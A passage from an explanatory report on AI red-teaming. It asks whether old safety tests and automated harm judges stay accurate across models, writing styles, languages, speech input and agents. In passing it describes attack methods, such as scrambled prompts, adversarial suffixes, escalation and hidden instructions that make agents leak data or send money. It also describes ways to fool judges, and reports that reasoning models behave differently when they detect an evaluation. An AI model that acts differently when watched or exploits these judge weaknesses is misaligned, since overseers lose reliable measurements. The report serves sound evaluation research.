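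Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house method that generated tests more directly from the same written aims, using five behaviours and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. Across more than ten kinds of behaviour, its judges typically agreed with people 80–90% of the time, and people agreed with each other about 90% of the time. These results are encouraging, but both methods wrote new tests, and neither used findings from an older product.

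Microsoft also cautions that vague policies still produce vague tests, and that artificial conversations can miss failures that occur in real use. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft describes a related problem with rerunning tests on newer models. Its researchers found that reasoning models behaved differently when they detected an evaluation, and were more likely to comply with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical or without consequences. An old test that looks artificial could therefore make a new product seem more dangerous than it is.

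### Testing, fixing and testing again

A finding also helps fix the product, which can make the test less informative. Microsoft put Phi-3 through several rounds of red teaming and safety training, covering a wide range of harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds partly because a fix can create new risks. The safety training for Phi-3's successor, Phi-3.5, was only in English but also helped in the three other languages the red team tried.

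If the company trains its chatbot on all 120 conversations about distress, the chatbot should do well when retested on them, but the company won't know whether it has learned to recognise distress or only those conversations. The company could instead train it on 80 and keep 40 for testing. Those 40 should include causes of distress that don't appear in the other 80. Otherwise, a chatbot that has learned to respond only to exam failure and bereavement could pass every test and still ignore somebody who has lost their job.

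Anyone who reuses the tests on a later product also needs to know which ones the company used for training. If the new product runs on the same model, a pass on those 80 conversations is weak evidence that the product is safe.

### Do old findings catch new failures?

Microsoft says techniques that expose weaknesses in one agent "almost always shed light on another", and that an attack that works on one system will often work on others with small changes, but it gives no figures. In "a variety of operations", Bullwinkel and colleagues used malicious instructions hidden in documents to change how models behaved and extract private data, which is decent evidence that a general type of attack carries over. But they don't say how many products they tried it on, so it could have worked on nearly all of them or on a minority. Each of their case studies describes a single system, and none follows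 a particular finding to a later product.

Most of the other evidence shows that people reuse the tools, but not how many failures the old tests found in new products. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as the year before. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft used RAMPART internally before releasing it. ASSERT works with more than 100 model endpoints, according to its GitHub page, responsibleai's *ASSERT*.

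The red teamers' experience deserves weight because few people have tested as many products, but they have no comparison group. When a team starts with old attacks and finds a weakness, nobody knows whether it would have found the same weakness without those attacks. Reusing old attacks could even make testing worse if testers spend so much time on familiar failures that they overlook new ones.

A controlled test would give two equally skilled teams the same new product and the same number of hours, but only one of them would get the archive of earlier findings. Reviewers who don't know which team found what would then judge the failures by the new product's own rules. The results might look like this:

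| Distinct failures found | Team with the archive | Team without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known from earlier products | 24 | 12 |
| New | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 27 | 21 |

With these invented numbers, the archive helps overall but leads the company to miss six new kinds of failure, which the total alone would not show. Reviewers should also record how serious each failure is, because one leak of private data could matter more than ten rude replies.

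The teams would also have to count successes in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they measure comparable things and measure them accurately. Suppose both teams test the same product with attacks that each work 5% of the time. If one team tries each attack once and the other counts an attack as successful when any of 20 attempts works, the first will report a success rate of about 5% and the second about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent.

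The comparison would need more than one product, since the archive might happen to suit any single one. A company that runs over 100 operations a year could randomly give some teams the archive at the start and others only after, say, the first week. Every product would still go through the old tests before release, and comparing the two groups' findings from the first week would show how much the archive helped.

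## Whether an evaluator stays accurate on other models and attacks

When red teamers count successful attacks, they usually use an automated judge to decide which ones succeeded. If the judge makes more mistakes on one product than on another, the counts aren't comparable, even if the attacks were fair. There is more direct experimental evidence on how accurate judges are across models than on any other part of the reuse question, because jailbreak researchers apply the same few judges to many models, and some have asked people to check the labels.

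*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal institute Mila, describes three changes that can make a judge less accurate. The first is a new model with a different style. Suppose a company's old chatbot refuses to explain forgery with "I can't help with that", while its replacement says "Great question!" and describes how famous forgers got caught, without giving any usable detail. A judge that associates enthusiasm with compliance may wrongly flag the new chatbot.

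The second change comes from attacks, some of which add strings of odd characters to a prompt. These can distort the reply so much that it looks nothing like the harmful text the judge was trained on. The third change is harder subject matter. Explicit violence is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda, so a judge that works well on a chatbot's usual topics may do badly on a news assistant's.

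### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

The researchers randomly chose 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and used them to attack four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of Google's Gemma. They used the five attack methods listed in the paper, though it gives the total as four in one place. The simplest method repeatedly sends the request unchanged. Another uses a second language model to keep rewording it. A third, called Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled versions. The other two search automatically for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply, and one of them uses a judge's scores to guide the search.

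An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened all the replies, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted anything from 3 upwards as harmful. They judged whether the model went along with the request, so malicious code counted even if it wouldn't run. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and recruited annotators through a labelling service for the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

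The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer replies at each step up the scale, which would limit the top three of the five levels to at most 60% of the total. If so, people judged that nearly four in five of the replies StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

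The researchers then built a set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. They tested four other judges on it: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

| Replies | Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, request sent as written | HarmBench | 45% |
| Larger Gemma model, request sent as written | HarmBench | 58% |
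| All models and attacks | Average of the four | 57% (53% in one caption) |

For the same kind of attack, the same judge was 13 points more accurate on one model's replies than on another's. Replies to these attacks were among the hardest to judge when they came from Llama, but not when they came from the larger Gemma model. A company therefore can't assume that an attack will affect the judge's accuracy on one model as it did on another. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.

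A different threshold wouldn't have helped much, because JailJudge often failed to score harmful replies above harmless ones. Given one harmful and one harmless reply chosen at random, a good judge will nearly always score the harmful one higher. On Llama's replies, JailJudge did so 64% of the time for the attack it handled best and 48% of the time for the one it handled worst, which is slightly worse than guessing.

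Combining the judges did not help either. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. When the other three judges had all mislabelled a reply, the fourth judge's accuracy fell, in one case from 54% to 17%. If the judges made their mistakes independently, it would have stayed at 54%. A company that gets the same verdict from three judges therefore has much less evidence than it would if their mistakes were independent.

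### Why the coin flip exaggerates

The study's weak point is that people labelled only the replies StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. This was reasonable because most attacks fail, so labelling the other replies too would have spent most of the budget on obvious refusals. But it left out the cases that automated judges classify most accurately. StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply that remained in the test, and judges tend to make the same mistakes.

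Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies and StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them. Of those 1,000, 220 are harmful, about the same share as in the study. The 9,000 it doesn't flag are all harmless. A second judge catches 60% of the harmful replies, but it also wrongly flags half of the 780 harmless replies that StrongREJECT flagged and 1% of the other 9,000.

| | Balanced sample of flagged replies | All 10,000 replies |
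|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 94% |
| Precision | 55% | 22% |
| True share of harmful replies | 50% | 2.2% |
| Share the judge flags | 55% | 6.1% |

This judge is about as accurate as chance in the balanced test but is right 94% of the time overall. So the paper's headline claim that judges are on average only slightly better than chance doesn't describe how they would perform on ordinary traffic, or even on all the replies to an attack. But as with the email summariser earlier, the judge's flags are less likely to be correct when harm is rarer, and that matters more than overall accuracy to a company that wants to count successful attacks.

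The filter could also have hidden false negatives. If StrongREJECT passed a harmful reply as harmless, no person saw it, so the study can't measure how much harm every judge missed.

False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts, because researchers normally count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. Best-of-N, for example, makes up to 10,000 attempts. A judge that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000 would still have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies, if its errors were independent. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for the share of flags that were wrong. A red team that used this attack to compare two products might be comparing how often the judge wrongly flags each product's harmless replies.

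The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. They also list the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. That is still low, and it is probably slightly inflated because they chose the requests using the same results. If people mostly misuse a company's product in ways that are hard to judge, a test limited to the easy requests will also miss most of the misuse.

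### The same answer in a different style

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares different replies from different models, so it can't fully separate style from content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) changed only the style. A language model rewrote 100 replies that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, each as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. A human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the original labels almost every time, so the rewriting had rarely changed whether a reply was harmful.

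The researchers report error rates for four judges. Converted into the number of replies out of 100 that each judge would flag, they look like this (the correct number is 50 in every cell):

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55 | 51 | 48 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 31 | 28 | 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 58 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 54 | 54 | 47 |

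When the replies became stories, HarmBench's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, so it missed 18 of the 50 harmful replies instead of 6. ShieldGemma's rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70. WildGuard's rose by 0.10 according to the results table and by 0.12 according to the text. Llama Guard 3's fell slightly, but it raised more false alarms. Bulleted lists made little difference to any of them.

With only 50 harmful replies, a change of 0.02 is a single reply, so the smaller differences aren't meaningful. The 12 extra misses are hard to dismiss, though. If the company in the earlier section had used the HarmBench judge on its chatbot and then on its fiction-writing assistant, the measured rate of harm could have fallen from 55% to 39% just because the assistant writes stories, and the company would probably have concluded that the assistant was safer.

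Eiras and colleagues also tested the judges against deliberate attempts to fool them. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it missed all 50 harmful ones once the researchers added harmless text before and after each. Few ordinary products would produce such replies by accident, but a company that chose its judge by accuracy on the original set would have picked the one that was easiest to fool.

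### Promising to help without helping

Some replies sound harmful but contain nothing useful. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, answers the request and would help somebody carry it out. Its dataset contains about 3,500 requests and replies, including harmful answers, refusals, answers to the wrong question and replies that promise help but give none, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it.

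Judges were bad at recognising replies that promised harmful help but did not provide it. GPT-4o, prompted with a widely used set of instructions, gave these replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though the instructions explicitly classify them as safe. When a user asked how to steal a neighbour's puppy, GPT-4o gave the maximum score of 1 to a reply that only promised a guide, and 0.667 to a reply that described real methods.

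For each request, Yang and colleagues checked whether an evaluator scored all the harmful replies above the harmless ones. A perfect evaluator would get 1. In the right-hand column, a tie earns half a point, so an evaluator that flagged everything would get 0.5.

| Evaluator | Overall | Empty promises only |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a known harmful answer | 0.823 | 0.976 |
| GPT-4o with StrongREJECT's instructions | 0.750 | 0.632 |
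| GPT-4o with JailbreakBench's instructions | 0.730 | 0.506 |
| HarmBench | 0.436 | 0.299 |
| WildGuard | 0.430 | 0.292 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.392 | 0.331 |

The best of these evaluators counts how many words of a known harmful answer also appear in the reply. Yang and colleagues call this result surprising, though it is less so for empty promises, which contain hardly any words to match. The method needs a known harmful answer for each request, which a company usually won't have. More practically, the researchers trained a small model on 300 examples, most of them chosen by word overlap, and it scored 0.896 overall. But on a separate set with human labels, it agreed with people 82.9% of the time, only slightly more often than HarmBench's classifier (82.5%).

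Whether an empty promise is harmless also depends on the product. A tutor for children shouldn't answer "Sure, here's how to steal a puppy" even if it then stops. But if a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous help, counting such answers as harmful can make a model with a friendlier style look more harmful than it is.

### Two judges and five million replies

The studies so far used at most a few thousand replies. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 replies from 25 models under 10 kinds of attack. They had no human labels on that scale, so they measured only how much the judges' results differed.

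StrongREJECT consistently counted fewer attacks as successful than the other judge did, as the researchers expected, because its definition of success is stricter. The gap varied by up to 24% across models and up to 25% across attacks. A constant gap would matter less, because both judges would still rank the models in the same order. The gap differed considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so a judge won't necessarily score two models the same way just because they share a base model.

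This can reverse a ranking. Suppose HarmBench reports that attacks succeed 60% of the time on one model and 65% on another. If StrongREJECT's figure is 5 points lower for the first and 24 points lower for the second, it reports 55% and 41%, so the second model looks safer even though the first looked safer under HarmBench.

Some of the disagreement between the judges in Beyer and colleagues' study comes from different definitions of harm. A reply that goes along with a request but gives no specific help could count as harmful under one judge's rules and not the other's, and both judges would be applying their own rules correctly. Beyer and colleagues argue that when two judges disagree, at least one of them must also disagree with people, but that holds only when everyone uses the same definition. The study therefore shows that the choice of judge can change a ranking, but not which of the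 two rankings is right.

Defences can change a model's style as much as attacks do. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges raise more false alarms on models protected by circuit breakers, a technique that trains a model to produce meaningless text when it starts to write something unsafe. A company that added this protection to its chatbot could make it safer but measure a smaller improvement than it achieved.

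### Replacing the judge

A company that uses a general language model as its judge will eventually have to replace it, if only because the provider retires the old version. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 as the judge for a platform they were building to test models that accept text, images, audio and video. Both judges labelled the same 190 replies with identical instructions.

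GPT-4o labelled 23 of the replies (12.1%) as full compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 9 (4.7%). In all 14 cases where their labels differed on full compliance, GPT-4o's was the more severe. On a dashboard, the change of judge would look like a 60% drop in full compliance, even if the product hadn't changed. The company can avoid this mistake the same way it would after a policy change, by rescoring some of its old outputs with the new judge.

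Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the evaluator over GPT-4o because it was more conservative and because GPT-4o was one of the models under test and had written the attacks. Neither reason shows that GPT-5.2 was more accurate. When people checked 140 of its labels, in a sample with extra borderline cases, it had caught 94% of the replies they considered full compliance, but they agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels. Full compliance was also hard for people to judge. Two annotators who labelled the same 50 replies reached a kappa of only 0.56 on full compliance, and 0.69 when partial compliance counted too.

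Where a researcher draws that line can change which attack looks most effective. These are the success rates of three attacks across six models, with about 1,190 attempts for each attack:

| Attack | Full compliance | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with harmless questions and escalating | 28.5% | 72.6% |
| Claiming authority or urgency from the start | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Rewriting a single request after each failure | 74.8% | 92.9% |

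The first two attacks are about equally effective if only full compliance counts, but the first is twice as effective as the second if partial compliance also counts. The third is by far the most effective either way.

Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard. The two agreed on whether a reply fully complied 98.3% of the time for single requests, but only 62.1% of the time for longer attacks. The second sample also contained far more borderline replies, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a company that saw 98% agreement when it checked its judge on single requests would have been badly wrong to expect the same on the longer attacks its red team uses.

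### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. The exercise, which OpenAI (2025) called the first of its kind, is an unusually clear case of safety tests being reused between rival companies.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which used simulated situations to look for flattery of the user, attempts at self-preservation and help with misuse, among other things. Some of the safeguards outside the models were switched off, so the results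 apply to the models and don't show which company's finished products are safer.

Both companies were cautious about what the tests could show. OpenAI said it was looking for models' tendencies and had not assessed full-scale threats. Anthropic called the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature", and VentureBeat quotes it as saying that designing the scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". If a company makes those choices while looking mostly at its own models, the test and the grader that scores its results may suit that company's models better than a rival's.

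Neither company needs to intend this. An earlier comparison of their models shows how large the effect of a grader can be. In 2024 OpenAI's researchers tested how well o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted jailbreaks on a public set of 313 requests. They published results from an automated judge and, in an appendix, from people. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed both sets of results, reading the automated figures off a chart:

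| Attacks resisted | Automated judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 87.5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9% | 90% |
| Difference | 8.6 points | 2 points |

The judge rated both models as less safe than people did, Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by only 4.5. By the judge's labels, o1 was safer, with a lead large enough that it would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time if the models were equally safe. The corresponding figure for the human labels was 38%, so o1's lead could easily have been chance. The human labels are still compatible with a lead of up to about 6 points for o1, so they don't prove that the models were equally safe. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's overall findings remain well supported because its researchers also used larger internal datasets. But a reader who saw only the automated results on this public set would have been much too confident about which model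 was safer.

### Comparisons that survive

A flawed judge can still support a comparison if its errors are about equally common on both sides, or if the difference is too large for them to explain. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that even small, noisy tests can reveal big effects. In Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, harmful requests sent as plain text got full compliance 3.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.8% for the attack that keeps rewriting them. None of the errors described in this section is nearly large enough to explain that gap.

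Comparisons between models need more care because some rankings depend on whether partial compliance counts. With the same rewriting attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied fully in 46% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 93%. Including partial compliance, the figures are 69% and 98%, so Claude complied far less often by either measure. GPT-4o complied fully less often than Gemini (83% against 93%), but its rate is slightly higher when partial compliance is included (99% against 98%). These results are therefore a poor basis for a company's choice between GPT-4o and Gemini.

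Changing the definition and adding a second judge are easy first checks. If either one changes the ranking, the ranking isn't reliable. Even if neither does, the ranking might still be wrong because judges share many of their mistakes, and only human labels on outputs from both products can show whether it is.

Comparisons of one product over time are more reliable, provided that its style stays the same. If the company adds a filter to its chatbot and changes nothing else, the filter can only reduce the number of harmful replies. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the judge may miss the same harmful replies as the filter. If the company instead moves the chatbot to a new model, even the direction of the change is uncertain, because the judge may be more or less accurate on the new model's replies.

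Comparisons are riskiest between products with different writing styles, such as the chatbot and the fiction assistant, because style alone can change a measured rate by 16 points.

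## Whether evaluators carry over to other languages, media and agents

After a change of writing style, the evaluator still reads English replies, but larger product changes give it something new to judge. If the company launches its chatbot in Japan, the evaluator has to recognise polite refusals in Japanese that aren't stated outright. If the company adds a voice mode, the evaluator may have to judge answers without access to the spoken requests. If the chatbot can send emails for users, the evaluator has to judge what the chatbot did as well as what it wrote.

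### A safe model and an accurate judge

The English-only safety training of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models also helped in the other languages that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested (Chinese, Spanish and Dutch). It is still unclear whether the same is true of languages with much less training text. This finding is about the model, and an evaluator could do badly in a language where the model does well.

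A company can't tell from the defect rate alone whether the chatbot's harmfulness or the judge's accuracy differs between languages. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms in either language. In English, 5% of the chatbot's replies are harmful and the judge misses a fifth of them, so the measured rate is 4%. In Japanese, 10% of replies are harmful but the judge misses three fifths of them, so the measured rate is again 4%. The company would conclude that its chatbot was equally safe in both languages.

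*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of AI safety institutes and government offices, led by Singapore's, tested models and a judge together. The network gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by MLCommons, and 251 were jailbreaks. A third language model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and people fluent in the language then labelled the replies too.

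By the human labels, one model's replies were acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%, and no language was more than about 10 to 15 points behind English. The models' safe behaviour therefore carried over fairly well, as it had for Phi-3.5. The judge's accuracy was less even:

| Language | Replies on which the judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
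| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of training text in each language doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. The low figure for Cantonese is also less reassuring because the Cantonese test left out the jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English. The Canadian team that labelled the Cantonese replies found the judge the most problematic part of the exercise. For example, it accepted replies that encouraged a harmful idea as long as they didn't give detailed steps.

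Across the languages, the judge and the annotators disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted this reply as factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator rejected it because so much practical detail seemed to encourage the test.

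If all the disagreements in Japanese were missed defects, a true defect rate of 25% would be measured as about 6%. If half of them were false alarms, the measured rate would be about right. Vij and colleagues' headline figures combine the two kinds of error, so a company couldn't use those figures to correct its own defect rate. The institutes also ran each test only once per language, with few annotators, and newer judges may do better.

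### What else changes with the language

In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers of those languages would find impolite. An evaluator trained on English refusals could easily misclassify a tactful refusal as help.

The models also produced more nonsense in languages with less training text. When a user asked in Telugu whether a certain man was somebody's biological parent, one model wrote an incomprehensible reply about a film star and then switched to English. Nobody could use that reply to invade anyone's privacy, but it isn't evidence that the model protects privacy. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases. Otherwise, a model could appear safer by producing more nonsense. For example, a chatbot that gave 8 harmful replies and 20 meaningless ones to 100 prompts would have a defect rate of 8%, compared with 10%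 if the company counted only the meaningful replies.

Sometimes the right label depends on the country. The Canadian team translated its prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. A company that translates its tests also needs to decide which country's rules the judge should apply.

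Two studies of Indian languages used kappa to measure agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 replies, and kappa averaged 0.63 across languages. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge reached 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. The second judge isn't necessarily better, because its scores cover only the choice between safe and unsafe, whereas GPT-4o also had to identify refusals and ambiguous replies.

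*IndicSafe* attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases because kappa rises when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", get partial credit. But kappa rises only from 0.64 to 0.67, which is weak evidence that the judge's errors were mostly near misses.

In both studies, the annotators and the judge worked from essentially the same guidelines. Their agreement shows that a judge can apply a written definition of harm to Hindi or Bengali text much as the annotators do, but not that the definition covers what people in India consider harmful. Wallach and colleagues raised this problem about human labels in general.

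Published accuracy figures may also come from a different task. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that distinguishes between models used to score other models' outputs and models used to label human-written text. If a judge is accurate on Bengali social media posts, the company still doesn't know how accurately the judge would score a chatbot's Bengali replies.

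### Spoken requests and written replies

A voice mode may change less for the evaluator than for the model. If users speak but the chatbot answers in writing, the judge still reads text. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make such models refuse harmful requests. It turned written requests into speech, played them to the models, and had an LLM judge label the written replies. To check the judge, people labelled 500 replies without knowing which model had written them, whether it had any added protection, or what the judge had decided.

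| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The evaluator has a false positive rate of 13.7% and a false negative rate of 1.6%. It agrees with human labels on 90.8% of replies, with a kappa of 0.81. Like the judge in *Blind Refusal*, it works better for screening than for measuring a defect rate, because it labels 45% of the replies in this sample unsafe, while people label 37% unsafe.

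In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. The judge apparently flagged these replies because of their topic. The judge in the institutes' exercise often made the opposite mistake, accepting harmful advice because it came with a warning. So a company can't use somebody else's results on replies that mix caution with a dangerous subject to predict whether its own judge will be too strict or too lenient.

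Lin and colleagues argue that, because the judge overstates harm, their defence must work at least as well as their results suggest. That follows only if false alarms are at least as common with the defence as without it. If the defence makes refusals shorter, the judge may have fewer explanations to wrongly flag, which would account for some of the measured improvement. Still, on one set of spoken requests to the model Qwen2-Audio, the defence cut the attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%, and errors of this size couldn't account for the whole drop.

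For some results, the researchers counted refusals by searching for English words and phrases such as "I cannot" and "avoid". This method would count "To avoid getting caught, wear gloves" as a refusal and miss a polite refusal in Japanese. It might work well enough on one model's English replies but fail when the model or the language changes.

Safeguards can also go wrong when they move to a new medium, and an evaluator that measures only harmful replies may not show it. One defence that Lin and colleagues tried, AdaShield, is a set of instructions written to protect models that read images. On the speech model Voxtral-Mini-3B, it cut successful attacks from 34.0% to 2.4%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.4% to 54.0%.

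Refusal rates alone can also overstate a loss of safety. Wang and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same harmful requests as ordinary text and as pictures of text. It refused 96% of the written requests and 71% of the pictures, but none of its valid replies to the pictures fully complied. The refusal rate leaves out empty or unusable replies, so it can fall without the model helping anyone do harm.

In both studies, the harm was still in written words. Lin and colleagues' check would help a company whose chatbot listens to speech, but it provides no evidence about evaluators of generated speech, where the same sentence can sound comforting or mocking depending on the voice. Evaluators of generated pictures and video face the problems that OpenAI met with DALL·E 3 and Sora.

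### When every step looks harmless

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. In one kind of test, a user asks an agent to post some tweets saved in a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. Opening the file and posting a tweet are both harmless in themselves. The agent's last message might be "All your tweets are now live", which would pass an evaluator that checks only for harmful text. To spot the leak, the evaluator has to connect what the agent read with where it sent it, and judge that the user wouldn't have wanted the password posted.

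A judge that sees one reply at a time can't do this. Wang and colleagues used such a judge and acknowledge that it may miss harm that emerges only over several turns.

The safety institutes therefore gave their judges the whole record when they moved from testing chat to testing agents. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that involved a document or web page with hidden instructions to leak data or send money. The rest were ordinary requests that could go wrong if the agent was careless, for instance if two contacts had the same name. Two language models judged each record, which included the task, the agent's reasoning, every tool it used, the results and the final message.

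The larger judge's verdict on whether the agent had passed differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller judge's differed on 23% to 41%. Some of the mistakes were basic, such as labelling a task benign when it was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. In other cases, an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People failed it for having begun, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. One judge wrote that the agent had begun the task but still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

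Part of this may be avoidable. The instructions required the judges to work out whether each task was malicious, which the institutes already knew because they had chosen the tasks. The French team wrote a version without that question. A company that writes its own tests could tell the judge what the user was trying to do and have it assess only whether the agent behaved well.

A failed test doesn't always mean that the agent did harm. Under the institutes' rules, an agent also fails if it refuses a harmless task, and on some ordinary requests it fails if it can't use its tools properly. Agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. So the company can't convert the two agents' average pass rates of 46% and 23% into defect rates of 54% and 77%.

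An agent's incompetence can also hide danger. Suppose an agent follows a hidden instruction to send money to a scammer but formats the payment incorrectly. No money is lost, so an evaluator that checks only the outcome will pass the agent. Once an update fixes the formatting, the same decision will send the user's money to the scammer. An evaluator that checks the agent's reasoning and attempted actions might catch the problem before then.

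Disagreement looks higher here than in the chat exercise, where the highest figure was 18.9%. But Seah and colleagues warn that the results aren't directly comparable, because the models, risks, languages and number of tests all changed. After feedback from the chat exercise, the organisers also kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing annotators. If those verdicts had swayed some annotators the first time, the chat exercise would have understated the disagreement.

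Comparisons between languages within the agent exercise are more reliable. The two judges disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were generally more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. A company that measured how lenient its judge was in English and corrected every other language by the same amount could make its Mandarin figure less accurate.

### Guard models outside their own interface

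*UNIGUARD*, by Pham and colleagues, compares guard models more directly. It tests them on different interfaces, the forms in which a guard model can receive a case, such as a single prompt, a conversation or a log of an agent's actions. One of the models, AgentDoG, was designed for agents. It reads the log of a whole task and looks for risks from the tools the agent uses, the information those tools return, and the order of the agent's steps.

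ATBench contains long logs of agents at work. PolicyGuardBench pairs such logs with a policy the agent should have followed, and DynaBench, described earlier, pairs conversations with a policy. All scores are F1, with unsafe cases as the positive class.

| Model | Designed for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
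| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations by agents | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard 4B | Conversations with a policy | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | Several interfaces | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The small Qwen3Guard model averages 78.4 on eight tests of ordinary prompts and replies. It scores 22 points lower on DynaBench, 69 lower on ATBench and 74 lower on PolicyGuardBench. These three tests differ from the other eight in subject and difficulty as well as interface, so the interface doesn't explain the whole drop. Even so, the model's score of 9.8 on ATBench means it caught only about one in twenty of the unsafe agent logs.

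PolicyGuard falls even further, from 87.6 to 7.1. Both of those benchmarks consist of agent logs, but ATBench has no policy to compare the logs with. A guard model that does well on one task with agent logs evidently won't necessarily do well on another.

AgentDoG's F1 drops much less, from 71.1 to 65.9 on DynaBench, but a guard model that flagged every conversation would also score 65.9, because 267 of DynaBench's 543 conversations are violations. AgentDoG may have been unable to tell violations from other conversations. A company that compared only the drops in F1 would think AgentDoG had carried over well.

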